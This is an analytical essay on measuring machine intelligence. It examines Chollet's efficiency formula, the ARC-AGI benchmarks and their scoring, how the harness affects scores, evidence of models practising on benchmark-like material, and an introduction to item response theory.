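Chollet published his definition in 2019, when a game-playing machine typically started with almost no knowledge and trained on one game. Many of today's leading AI systems are built on language models, which go through *pretraining*: developers train them to predict text from an enormous corpus before anyone gives them a particular task. Pretraining makes Chollet's formula hard to apply, because the formula depends on how the learner is separated from its knowledge.

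### Is pretraining a prior, experience or part of the learner?

Suppose a pretrained model solves a new puzzle whose shortest adequate solution is 100 bits long, with 70 of those bits already in the model from pretraining and the other 30 in the puzzle's worked examples. If the simplest program that fits the examples leaves out 20 of those 30 bits, the generalization difficulty is 20/100, or 0.2.

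If we start observing when the model is first given the puzzle, pretraining counts as a prior. $P$ is then 0.7, $E$ is 0.3, and the score is 0.2.

If we start with the untrained network, pretraining counts as experience. Suppose the network had to be shown each of the 70 bits ten times before it retained it. Pretraining then adds 7 to $E$, and the score falls to about 0.03, assuming that $GD$ stays the same.

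We could also say that pretraining built the learner, as evolution built the brain, and count it as neither priors nor experience. The denominator would then include only the 30 bits from the examples.

| Treatment of pretraining | $P$ | $E$ | $GD$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0 | 7.3 | 0.2 | about 0.03 |
| Part of the learner | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | about 0.67 |

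The model and its answer are the same in every row, but the highest score is more than 20 times the lowest.

Chollet's formal set-up is a reason to treat pretraining as a prior, since each system begins a task with whatever is built into it. But his discussion of human priors is a reason to treat some pretraining as part of the learner. He distinguishes *knowledge priors*, such as the expectation that objects persist or that other agents have goals, from *meta-learning priors*, which govern how a person learns, such as the assumption that information about the world is modular and hierarchical. He thinks a fair test should control for knowledge priors, but that meta-learning priors are part of intelligence.

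The formula does not make this distinction. $P$ covers all the information the initial system contains about the solution, and Chollet counts the learning procedure as part of that system. A procedure with good assumptions about the world may contain information about many solutions. Some of what Chollet calls intelligence therefore ends up in the denominator, where it lowers the score.

Leaving meta-learning priors out of $P$ would solve this only if we could identify them. Chollet admits in a footnote that the boundary between these priors and knowledge is subjective, because knowledge helps people acquire skills, and that the brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could go in either category. The boundary may be even harder to draw in language models. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they can automate work only in domains that their training covered well and where answers can be checked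 exactly, which suggests that their reasoning is tied to their knowledge. If so, it may be impossible to subtract a model's knowledge without also subtracting some of its ability to learn.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a case where the boundary matters a great deal. Further training on just 1,000 examples brought a pretrained model's reasoning up to the level of a much more heavily trained one. The paper attributes this to ability the model had already acquired from trillions of *tokens* (words or parts of words) of proofs, code and other text. Whether the model looks like a brilliant learner or a very slow one therefore depends on whether we count those tokens or only the 1,000 examples.

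The comparison with people depends on whether pretraining is more like evolution or more like school. Chollet describes evolution as passing on very little information, only what affected survival and stayed true for a very long time. People are therefore probably not born knowing much that other primates don't. Pretraining on a corpus full of mathematical proofs seems much closer to schooling, which is a reason to count it as experience whenever we count a person's schooling. The match is imperfect, because an untrained network may also have to learn from its data that objects persist, which a baby gets from its genes.

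In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) adopt Chollet's definition but count any relevant "in-built structural advantage" against a learner. They also conclude that chimpanzees are less intelligent than people in the domain of language, because they learn sign language much more slowly. These positions are in tension, because if human brains evolved for language, people have the kind of advantage that should count against them.

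Chen objects that children learn better than adults, so the definition implies that human intelligence declines with age. This objection is fair if we treat the child and the adult as separate systems and start observing both today, but if we start at birth, they are one system at two points in its curriculum. Chen also worries that machines would far outscore people by memorizing hundreds of thousands of items. This objection is easier to answer, since a task that requires only memorizing has almost no generalization difficulty and earns almost no credit.

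The best reply to the boundary problem is to test systems on tasks where pretraining barely helps, because the choice of boundary then hardly affects the score. Suppose the model in the example starts with only 2 of the 100 bits and gets the other 98 from the puzzle. With the same $GD$ and the same tenfold repetition, it scores 0.20 if pretraining counts as a prior, 0.17 if it counts as experience, and 0.20 if it counts as part of the learner.

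It is difficult to keep test tasks unfamiliar to the systems being tested. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that leading models had trained, perhaps incidentally, on so many puzzles like those in the benchmark's two earlier versions that they had less need to adapt during the test. Chollet originally advised against testing any system with more extensive priors than the test assumes, which would exclude pretrained language models from most tests of this kind.

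### Who chooses the tasks?

The values placed on the tasks can decide which system ranks higher, even when neither system changes. Suppose one system scores 1.0 at learning languages and 0.2 at learning to design molecules, while another scores 0.3 and 0.8. With equal weights, the first system has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.55. If the molecule scores are multiplied by three, the averages become 0.8 and 1.35, and the second system ranks higher.

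Chollet accepts that these values are subjective, and defends his human frame of reference as necessary by comparing intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. But even the fittest person could not cope on the surface of Venus. Human minds are similarly limited. People are excellent at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively helpless in four. He thinks researchers cannot yet meaningfully assess intelligence on any tasks except those relevant to people.

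He also observes that people are slow to recognize unfamiliar kinds of intelligence, citing octopus camouflage as an example. This seems to count against his conclusion, because if people overlook abilities unlike their own, a test built around human tasks will leave them out too. Universal psychometrics instead tries to measure any cognitive system on scales that do not take humans as the standard.

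Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to keep Chollet's emphasis on learning but drop the human benchmark. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers can easily beat him. They consider it a mistake to call human intelligence "general". As a goal for the field, they propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

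This proposal does not remove the subjectivity, because somebody has to decide which tasks are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined usefulness, and leave the choice between economic value, social agreement and other standards to later work. Their measure also relies on speed alone, which does not show how much a system already knew. A developer could therefore make a system look adaptable by giving it most of the answers in advance, which Chollet's measure was designed to prevent.

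The opposite risk is a scope that is too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that tests based on Chollet's definition may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The definition lets anyone add tasks to the scope, but a published score covers only the tasks in the test.

I doubt any measure that averages over tasks can avoid this problem. Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the choice of reference machine, though they look impersonal. Chollet's weights are at least visible, so a reader who disagrees with them can recalculate the average if the tester publishes a score for each task.

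### Can a proxy replace the formula?

Gurevich wrote his critique of Chollet as a dialogue with a former student called Quisani. In it, Gurevich sketches a proof of his claim that no algorithm can approximate complexity within a fixed error.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a computer could always estimate a string's complexity to within $N$ bits. Subtracting $N$ from the estimate would give a guaranteed minimum for the true complexity. If these minimums could be as large as we like, a short program could search through all strings until it found one with a guaranteed minimum of, say, a billion bits, and then print it. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, but no program that short can print a string that complex.

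So the guaranteed minimum must have an upper bound. The true complexity is at most $2N$ above the guaranteed minimum, so it would have an upper bound too. But there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs below any given length, so complexity cannot have an upper bound. The supposed estimator therefore cannot exist.

We can still find upper limits on complexity. If a file compresses to 1,000 bits, its complexity is at most about 1,000 bits plus the length of the program that unpacks it. But this does not help much with $P$ and $E$, which are differences between complexities. If we know only that one complexity is at most 1,000 bits and another is at most 800, we can't tell which is larger or by how much.

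Chollet's practical answer is to skip the formula and rank systems with similar priors by how much experience they need to reach a shared threshold. A tester can count examples or moves as a rough measure of experience. This works reasonably well for two similar programs, but less well for a language model and a person, whose priors differ.

Researchers can also build tasks whose difficulty is known in advance. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) uses small artificial worlds governed by combinations of rules. The experimenter sets the difficulty by choosing how many rules, and which ones, to hold out of training. This makes generalization measurable, but only within a very small scope. According to the paper, three of its four levels test new cases of a familiar kind, and the fourth is only a small step towards the broader generalization that interests Chollet.

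### The lucky guesser

Because the formula divides by priors plus experience ($P + E$), the score can rise without limit as both approach zero. A machine that has no prior knowledge, doesn't learn and occasionally guesses right might therefore get a very high score.

Chollet's definitions give some protection against rewarding luck. A program's skill is its average score over all possible evaluations, so a program that tosses a coin for each answer cannot pass a 90 per cent threshold through one lucky session. To succeed by luck, the machine would have to guess a whole program that works. The formula also multiplies the credit for success by the probability of success.

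To see whether this is enough, suppose that the solution to a task is $k$ bits long, that no other program passes, and that a machine guesses programs of that length at random. It succeeds with probability $2^{-k}$. Suppose it starts with no priors, and training offers it one relevant bit, which it ignores. That bit still counts as experience, so $P + E = 1/k$. Since $GD$ is at most 1, the score is at most

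$$2^{-k} \times \frac{1}{1/k} = k \, 2^{-k}$$

The limit is 0.5 for a 2-bit solution, which would beat many real learners, but it falls to about 0.01 for a 10-bit solution and about $10^{-28}$ for a 100-bit solution. As solutions get longer, the penalty for relying on luck grows much faster than the reward for having little information, so the guesser is a problem mainly for very simple tasks or tasks that many different programs would pass.

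These safeguards don't cover the case where $P + E$ is exactly zero. The formula then divides by zero and gives no score, no matter how rarely the machine succeeds. One could fix this by setting $P + E$ to at least one bit for every system.

The design of *ARC-AGI-3* deals with both problems. It aims to include a level only if random play beats it at most once in 10,000 attempts, although it tolerates some luck on the easy opening levels. It also limits the credit for unusual efficiency. If people need 20 moves to complete a level and a machine finds a trick that takes two, the machine is ten times as efficient but is scored as only 1.15 times as efficient. This limit is sensible for testing whether machines have reached the human level, but it hides how far beyond that level they have gone.

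### Compute, time and energy

When Quisani asks what efficiency means, Gurevich's answer includes using less computing power and applying knowledge from earlier tasks. Chollet's main formula covers neither.

Chollet deliberately left out computing power. He thought that information efficiency was the most useful target for research in 2019, and that it often serves as a proxy for saving energy and avoiding risk. An animal that learns from fewer attempts usually spends less energy and meets less danger. The proxy is less reliable for a computer, which can try millions of candidate solutions against the same few examples.

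*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that attempt Chollet's puzzles, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. The survey treats this as support for Chollet's definition. But its analysis compares performance with cost, which is not in his formula, so the finding seems to be better evidence that the formula needs another term.

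*ARC-AGI-3* claims to combine data, time, computing power and risk into one number by counting the actions a player takes. But it does not count reasoning steps that leave the game unchanged, so a machine could think for a day before each move and get the same score as one that moved at once. The official results show the cost of each run alongside the score, which is probably better than hiding it in a single figure.

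Other researchers include resource use in the measure itself. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) measures the explanatory knowledge that a system gains per unit of time, computation or data. Conclusions that already followed from what the system knew do not count. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) studies energy use, starting from a simplified version of Legg and Hutter's measure, a weighted sum of performance over a finite list of tasks. It measures an algorithm together with the hardware that runs it, so the same program can score differently on different machines.

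Adding such terms to Chollet's formula would require deciding how many joules are worth one bit of experience, and the answer would reasonably differ between a satellite and a data centre.

### Other definitions based on learning and limited resources

The AI researcher Pei Wang includes limited resources in his definition of intelligence, which is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" (*On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). In his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he explains that any real system's hardware can store only so much data and process it only so fast. He contrasts intelligent systems with systems whose responses are fixed in advance. An intelligent system may give a different solution to the same problem the next time, because it has learned something in the meantime.

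Chen reports a survey in which 56 per cent of respondents, who included researchers and AI engineers, agreed with Wang's definition, more than agreed with any of the eight others. Chen still finds it too broad. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, survive freezing temperatures and high pressures, and some viruses can infect several species, but few people would call either intelligent. Wang can answer that his book limits intelligence to adaptation driven by experience, whereas tardigrades evolved the ability to survive freezing and did not learn it.

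Wang's definition specifies what kind of system counts as intelligent but does not by itself provide a score. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people speak of intelligent animals and human experts. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) goes further by not requiring learning. It argues that a language model with permanently fixed parameters can still be intelligent in a domain where it reliably gives correct answers, and it treats Chollet's efficiency as a separate dimension of intelligence. A model with fixed parameters can still use examples in the text it is reading, though. Whether it has learned from them depends on whether that text counts as part of the system, which is the boundary problem again.

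Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, bases his definition of intelligence on the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. His formal version is similar to Legg and Hutter's but gives more weight to the goals and environments that matter for the system being assessed. He also proposed a variant that divides performance by the computing resources used, which Chollet's formula leaves out. But this variant doesn't account for priors or experience, so a program whose developers had written in all the answers could score very well if it needed little computation.

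## The ARC tests

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that most people can solve without practice. It is now called ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize has released two successors, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Machines did badly on each at first and have since scored above 90 per cent on all three. But the tests measure only some of the terms in Chollet's formula, so these scores are not strong evidence of rising intelligence in his sense.

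### A puzzle and the knowledge it needs

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average in the original set. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, in ten colours. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker then sees a new grid and has to apply the rule to it, choosing the size of the answer grid and the colour of every cell. There is no partial credit for an answer that is nearly right.

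In one of Chollet's puzzles, the first grid of each pair contains a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart. In the second, the red shape has moved towards the blue one until they touch. To solve this, a person has to see a patch of red cells as a single thing, imagine it moving between still pictures, and treat contact as the reason it stops. The solution is little help with other puzzles, where the rule may be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to pick out the most common shape.

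The puzzles are meant to require only *Core Knowledge*, a term from developmental psychology for a small set of concepts that people seem to have from birth or soon after. Chollet includes the ideas that objects hold together, persist when hidden and affect each other on contact, and that some things pursue goals. He also includes counting and comparing quantities up to about ten, and simple geometry such as lines, symmetry, and being inside or outside something. He leaves out language and pictures of real-world objects because people have to learn about those. He admits that what people know innately is still an open question, so ARC may not capture it correctly.

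### Which terms of the formula the tests cover

Chollet's formula divides the generalization difficulty of a task by the priors and experience that a system uses to master it. None of the ARC tests calculates this ratio. The two older versions measure the percentage of puzzles solved, and ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games, measures how few moves a player needs.

| Term | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
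|---|---|---|
| Scope and values | Fixed: puzzles with equal weight | Fixed: games, with more weight on later levels |
| Skill threshold | Fixed: an exactly correct grid | Fixed: a completed level |
| Experience | Fixed: a few examples per puzzle | Approximated by the number of moves |
| Priors | Assumed to be Core Knowledge, but not measured | Assumed to be Core Knowledge, but not measured |
| Generalization difficulty | Approximated by unique, hidden puzzles | Approximated by new, hidden games |

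Every test-taker sees the same few examples, so the percentage of puzzles solved can substitute for the formula as long as priors are equal. But the tests cannot show what a machine already knew, so a model that has practised on a million similar puzzles gets the same credit for a correct grid as one that has never seen any.

Chollet says one of ARC's weaknesses is that it doesn't quantify generalization difficulty. He planned to estimate each puzzle's difficulty from how well people do on it, then check whether the estimates matched an approximation of his formula, which would have tested the formula as well as the puzzles.

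*ARC-AGI-3* describes a rough check, closer to the formula, that the benchmark's designers use to compare two games. They ask whether one program could solve both games while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If it could, the games probably have too much in common.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The original set has 1,000 puzzles, of which Chollet published 800 and kept 200 private. His human baseline came from only three people, all with high IQs, who worked separately. Every puzzle was solved by at least one of them, which shows that the puzzles are solvable but not that a typical person can solve them all. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites a later study in which people averaged 64 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles.

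The winners of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores rose little until 2024, when the best competition entry reached about 54 per cent. It used test-time training, in which a system adjusts its own parameters on a puzzle's examples before answering. Soon afterwards, Chollet and his colleagues tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, a *reasoning model*, meaning a language model that works through many intermediate steps before answering. On another hidden set of puzzles, it scored 76 per cent at low effort and 88 per cent at high effort. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

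ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but uses harder rules, which often have several steps or give symbols a meaning the solver has to work out. People take about 300 seconds on a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for the original. More than 400 untrained people helped calibrate it, and ARC Prize (2025) kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within the permitted attempts. It has 1,000 training puzzles, 120 public evaluation puzzles and two hidden sets of 120, as eWeek reported at the launch.

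Language models without extra reasoning scored zero at that point, and o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025. The winning team in that year's competition reached 24 per cent with a small model trained on synthetic puzzles, for $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

Chollet suspected from the start that a few fixed examples and right-or-wrong scoring were too limiting. He suggested letting the test-taker ask for new cases until it could solve any of them, and scoring it by how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 does something similar with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

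Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two of ten people finished each game, not that most people finish most games. *ARC-AGI-3* counts 486 participants across all the games considered, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* counts 458 in the published data.

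A machine's score on a level depends on how many moves it made, $a$, and how many a fairly good human player made, $h$:

$$S = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

To find $h$, the designers rank the people who completed the level from fewest moves to most and take the middle one, who is third if four or five people completed it. A machine that needs as many moves as this person scores 100 per cent on the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3* gives 115 per cent as the maximum score for a level, although the printed formula would allow about 132 per cent because it squares the capped ratio.

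Later levels carry more weight. Suppose a game has five levels, with weights of 1 to 5. A machine matches the human player on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many moves on level 2, and never finishes level 4. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 1}{15} = 30\%$$

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that, because of the squaring, a machine that needs twice as many moves as the human player gets only a quarter of the credit. These percentages are therefore not fractions of human efficiency. A rise from 25 to 100 per cent could come from a machine that finished every level both times but used half as many moves the second time.

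Ordinary people also score well below 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible because many testers didn't finish and half of those who did were less efficient than the median. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the newsletter writer Alberto's claim, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that people reliably score above 90 per cent.

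When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best machine score, 0.37 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human standard was then the second-best of the ten players. By April, ARC Prize had switched to the easier standard described above, and Claude Opus 4.6's revised score was 0.50 per cent, the highest of the launch scores.

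In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

### One model, two harnesses

That software is the *harness*. It passes each new grid to the model, passes the model's move back to the game, and determines what the model can remember between moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes old material when the record gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models (costs here are to the nearest thousand dollars):

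| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

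OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, when it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play grew too long. When OpenAI fixed both problems, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the higher score with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but the public games are easier than the hidden games used to score Opus 5.

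This suggests that the standard harness measures both how well a model learns a game and how well it keeps track of the game through its own notes. That may also explain an odd result in the table, where Astra did better on the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. A model with no private reasoning may do its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

The right score depends on the comparison. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. The provider's harness therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people, since it adds memory but no advice about the games.

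Other harnesses do contain advice. Researchers at Duke University wrote one after seeing three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and stayed at zero on another. Here the score depended heavily on how well the researchers' strategy suited the game. Chollet drew a similar distinction in his July reply to OpenAI. He rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every customer, provided that the settings and the cost are reported with the results.

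Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent are not comparable, because the two models used different harnesses. Much of the press compared them, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 per cent in July to 62.7 per cent in September. Because the harness affects the score, the scores below 1 per cent in March may have understated what those models could learn, though nobody can say by how much without running them again.

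### Do models find the intended rule?

A correct grid does not show which rule produced it. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced simpler puzzles for studying this, ten for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The puzzles for one concept differ in other respects, so a solver with only a superficial grasp of the concept should fail some of them. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues tested GPT-4 on these puzzles and concluded that a large gap remained between machines and people.

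Two years later the gap in accuracy had closed. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave the puzzles to o3 as grids of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. It got 77 per cent right at medium effort, against 73 per cent for people who saw coloured pictures. The researchers also asked for the rule in words and compared it with the rule the designers intended.

One puzzle requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects from a stack. Claude Sonnet 4 and a human participant both gave this rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for the colour, and remove the first two. That rule fits every example, but it relies on digits that are arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

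About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or unintended. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. However, Beger and colleagues could not classify another 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those were also wrong or unintended, the human figure would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and the wording of the rules also suggests a real difference. People mostly wrote about objects and shapes, while the models wrote more often about cells, rows and values. But people saw no digits, so they could not have used them as a shortcut.

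Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures and could run code, it drew the right grid only 29 per cent of the time but stated the intended rule 40 per cent of the time. It often found the rule but drew the wrong grid, apparently because it misread the picture.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer models on 1,600 new puzzles that no model could have seen. A program generates each puzzle by combining a scene, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. This let the researchers set ten test grids per puzzle instead of three. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

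If a model had an independent 63 per cent chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right only about 1 per cent of the time. The actual rate, though low, is much higher than that, so the model seems to have a dependable rule for some puzzles and a partial one for many others.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. Puzzles that involve the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produce similar patterns inside the model even when their rules otherwise differ considerably. The patterns depend much less on broader concepts such as containment. So the models form abstractions, but mostly not the ones the puzzles' designers had in mind. Neither study includes the models that set the records of July and September 2026, which may do better.

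### Better learners or better preparation?

Scores may have risen because models have become more efficient at acquiring skills, or because developers have supplied more relevant knowledge, practice and computing power, as Chollet feared they would. Both have probably happened, and different kinds of evidence support each.

The number of moves is the best evidence for more efficient learning. In the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about 52 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game, recording the state of the board and the order of planned moves. Since the games were hidden, it can't have been repeating stored solutions.

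According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models without extra reasoning still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of rapid growth in their training data. If exposure to more text were enough to do well on the test, those models should have improved too.

But a model that can't memorize the answers to a hidden test set can still practise on similar puzzles. Chollet wanted ARC to be impossible to practise for, and wrote the puzzles by hand partly for that reason. Since then, other researchers have published several programs that generate ARC-style puzzles in bulk. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. With enough practice, a supposedly new puzzle is close to one the model has already solved.

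The evidence in *ARC-AGI-3* for such practice on the two older tests comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received ARC puzzles as plain digits, with no mention of ARC or colours, but in its reasoning it called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC uses for those digits. This shows that the model had seen a good deal of ARC material, though not how much of its score came from that material. Beger and colleagues also report preliminary signs that models have overfitted to the usual coding of digits in both tests.

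ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to practise for, because its designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. ARC Prize reports that one entrant in the current competition found results on the public games to be a poor guide to results on the hidden ones. ARC Prize has also set up an outside academic panel to audit its testing, which is useful because five AI companies sponsor the benchmark.

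Even so, there is some evidence of preparation. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format had become public. The Decoder reports the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of games with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on games that combined rules in less familiar ways. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, but his test cannot show what Anthropic trained the model on.

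Cost per task is less informative than it looks. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 per game, averaged over the 55 games in that hidden set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra was therefore expensive even though it used few moves. But its best scores on the standard harness were also its cheapest, presumably because a model that understands a game sooner wastes fewer moves. The high score was therefore not simply a result of spending more on each game.

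ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost on the grounds that true intelligence solves problems with minimal resources. The plot includes the cost of taking the test but not the cost of pretraining or of any practice on similar games. A falling cost per task could therefore mean that models have become better learners, or that they did most of their learning beforehand.

Chollet's formula divides by the sum of priors and experience. Astra needs very little experience of a new game of this kind, less than most of the people who completed the same levels, but its priors are unknown and probably far greater than theirs. A useful comparison would be with people who had played thousands of similar puzzle games, since they would presumably need fewer moves than ARC Prize's testers did. If Astra needed even fewer moves than these players, it would be much harder to attribute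 its score to practice.

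## Item response theory: ability inferred from answers

A test score depends on how able the test-taker is and how hard the questions are. Someone who gets 60 per cent on a hard test may be more able than someone who gets 80 per cent on an easy one. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that separate the two factors. Psychometricians developed it mainly in the 1950s and 1960s, and examiners now use it for large examinations such as the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. They use a table of right and wrong answers to infer each question's difficulty and a hidden quantity for each test-taker, called *ability*.

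IRT needs much less information than Chollet's formula because it uses only a system's answers, not its priors or experience. But ability, like skill in Chollet's sense, describes only how well the system performs now, not how it came to perform that way.

### One, two and three parameters

The simplest model has one parameter for each question, its difficulty $b$. If a test-taker has ability $\theta$, the chance of a right answer is

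$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. If the two are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. On a question of difficulty 0, a test-taker of ability 1 has a 73 per cent chance and one of ability 2 has an 88 per cent chance. The chance keeps rising with ability but never quite reaches 100 per cent.

Some questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model allows for this by multiplying the gap by the question's *discrimination*, $a$:

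$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

A test-taker of ability 1 has an 88 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 if the question's discrimination is 2. If the discrimination is 0.1, the chance is only 52 per cent, so the question is nearly useless for telling people apart.

The three-parameter model adds a floor for guessing, $c$. On a multiple-choice question with four options, even someone who knows nothing should be right about a quarter of the time. The formula becomes

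$$P = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

With a floor of 25 per cent and a discrimination of 1, the test-taker of ability 1 answers correctly with probability $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.73$, or about 80 per cent. The table gives the chance of success on a question of difficulty 0 under different settings.

| Ability | $a = 1$, no guessing | $a = 2$, no guessing | $a = 1$, guessing floor of 25% |
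|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 91% |

All three models assume that a single ability underlies the answers. They also assume that, once we know a test-taker's ability, the answer to one question gives us no further information about the answer to another. AI systems can easily break the second assumption. If a batch of test questions leaked into a system's training data, a correct answer to one suggests that the system will get the others right too, whatever its ability.

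### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Suppose first that we know how difficult the questions are. A test has three questions, of difficulty −1, 0 and 1, and a test-taker gets the first two right and the third wrong. To estimate the test-taker's ability, we calculate how probable this pattern of answers would be at different abilities. In the one-parameter model, the probability is 27 per cent at an ability of 0, 33 per cent at 0.8 and 23 per cent at 2. No other ability makes the pattern noticeably more probable than 0.8 does, so we estimate the ability as 0.8.

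In the one-parameter model, a simpler way to find the most probable ability is to look for the one at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. At an ability of 0.8, the three chances of success are 86, 69 and 45 per cent, which add up to 2.0 expected right answers.

In the one-parameter model, two people who answer the same questions and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate, regardless of which ones they got right. In the two-parameter model, each right answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination.

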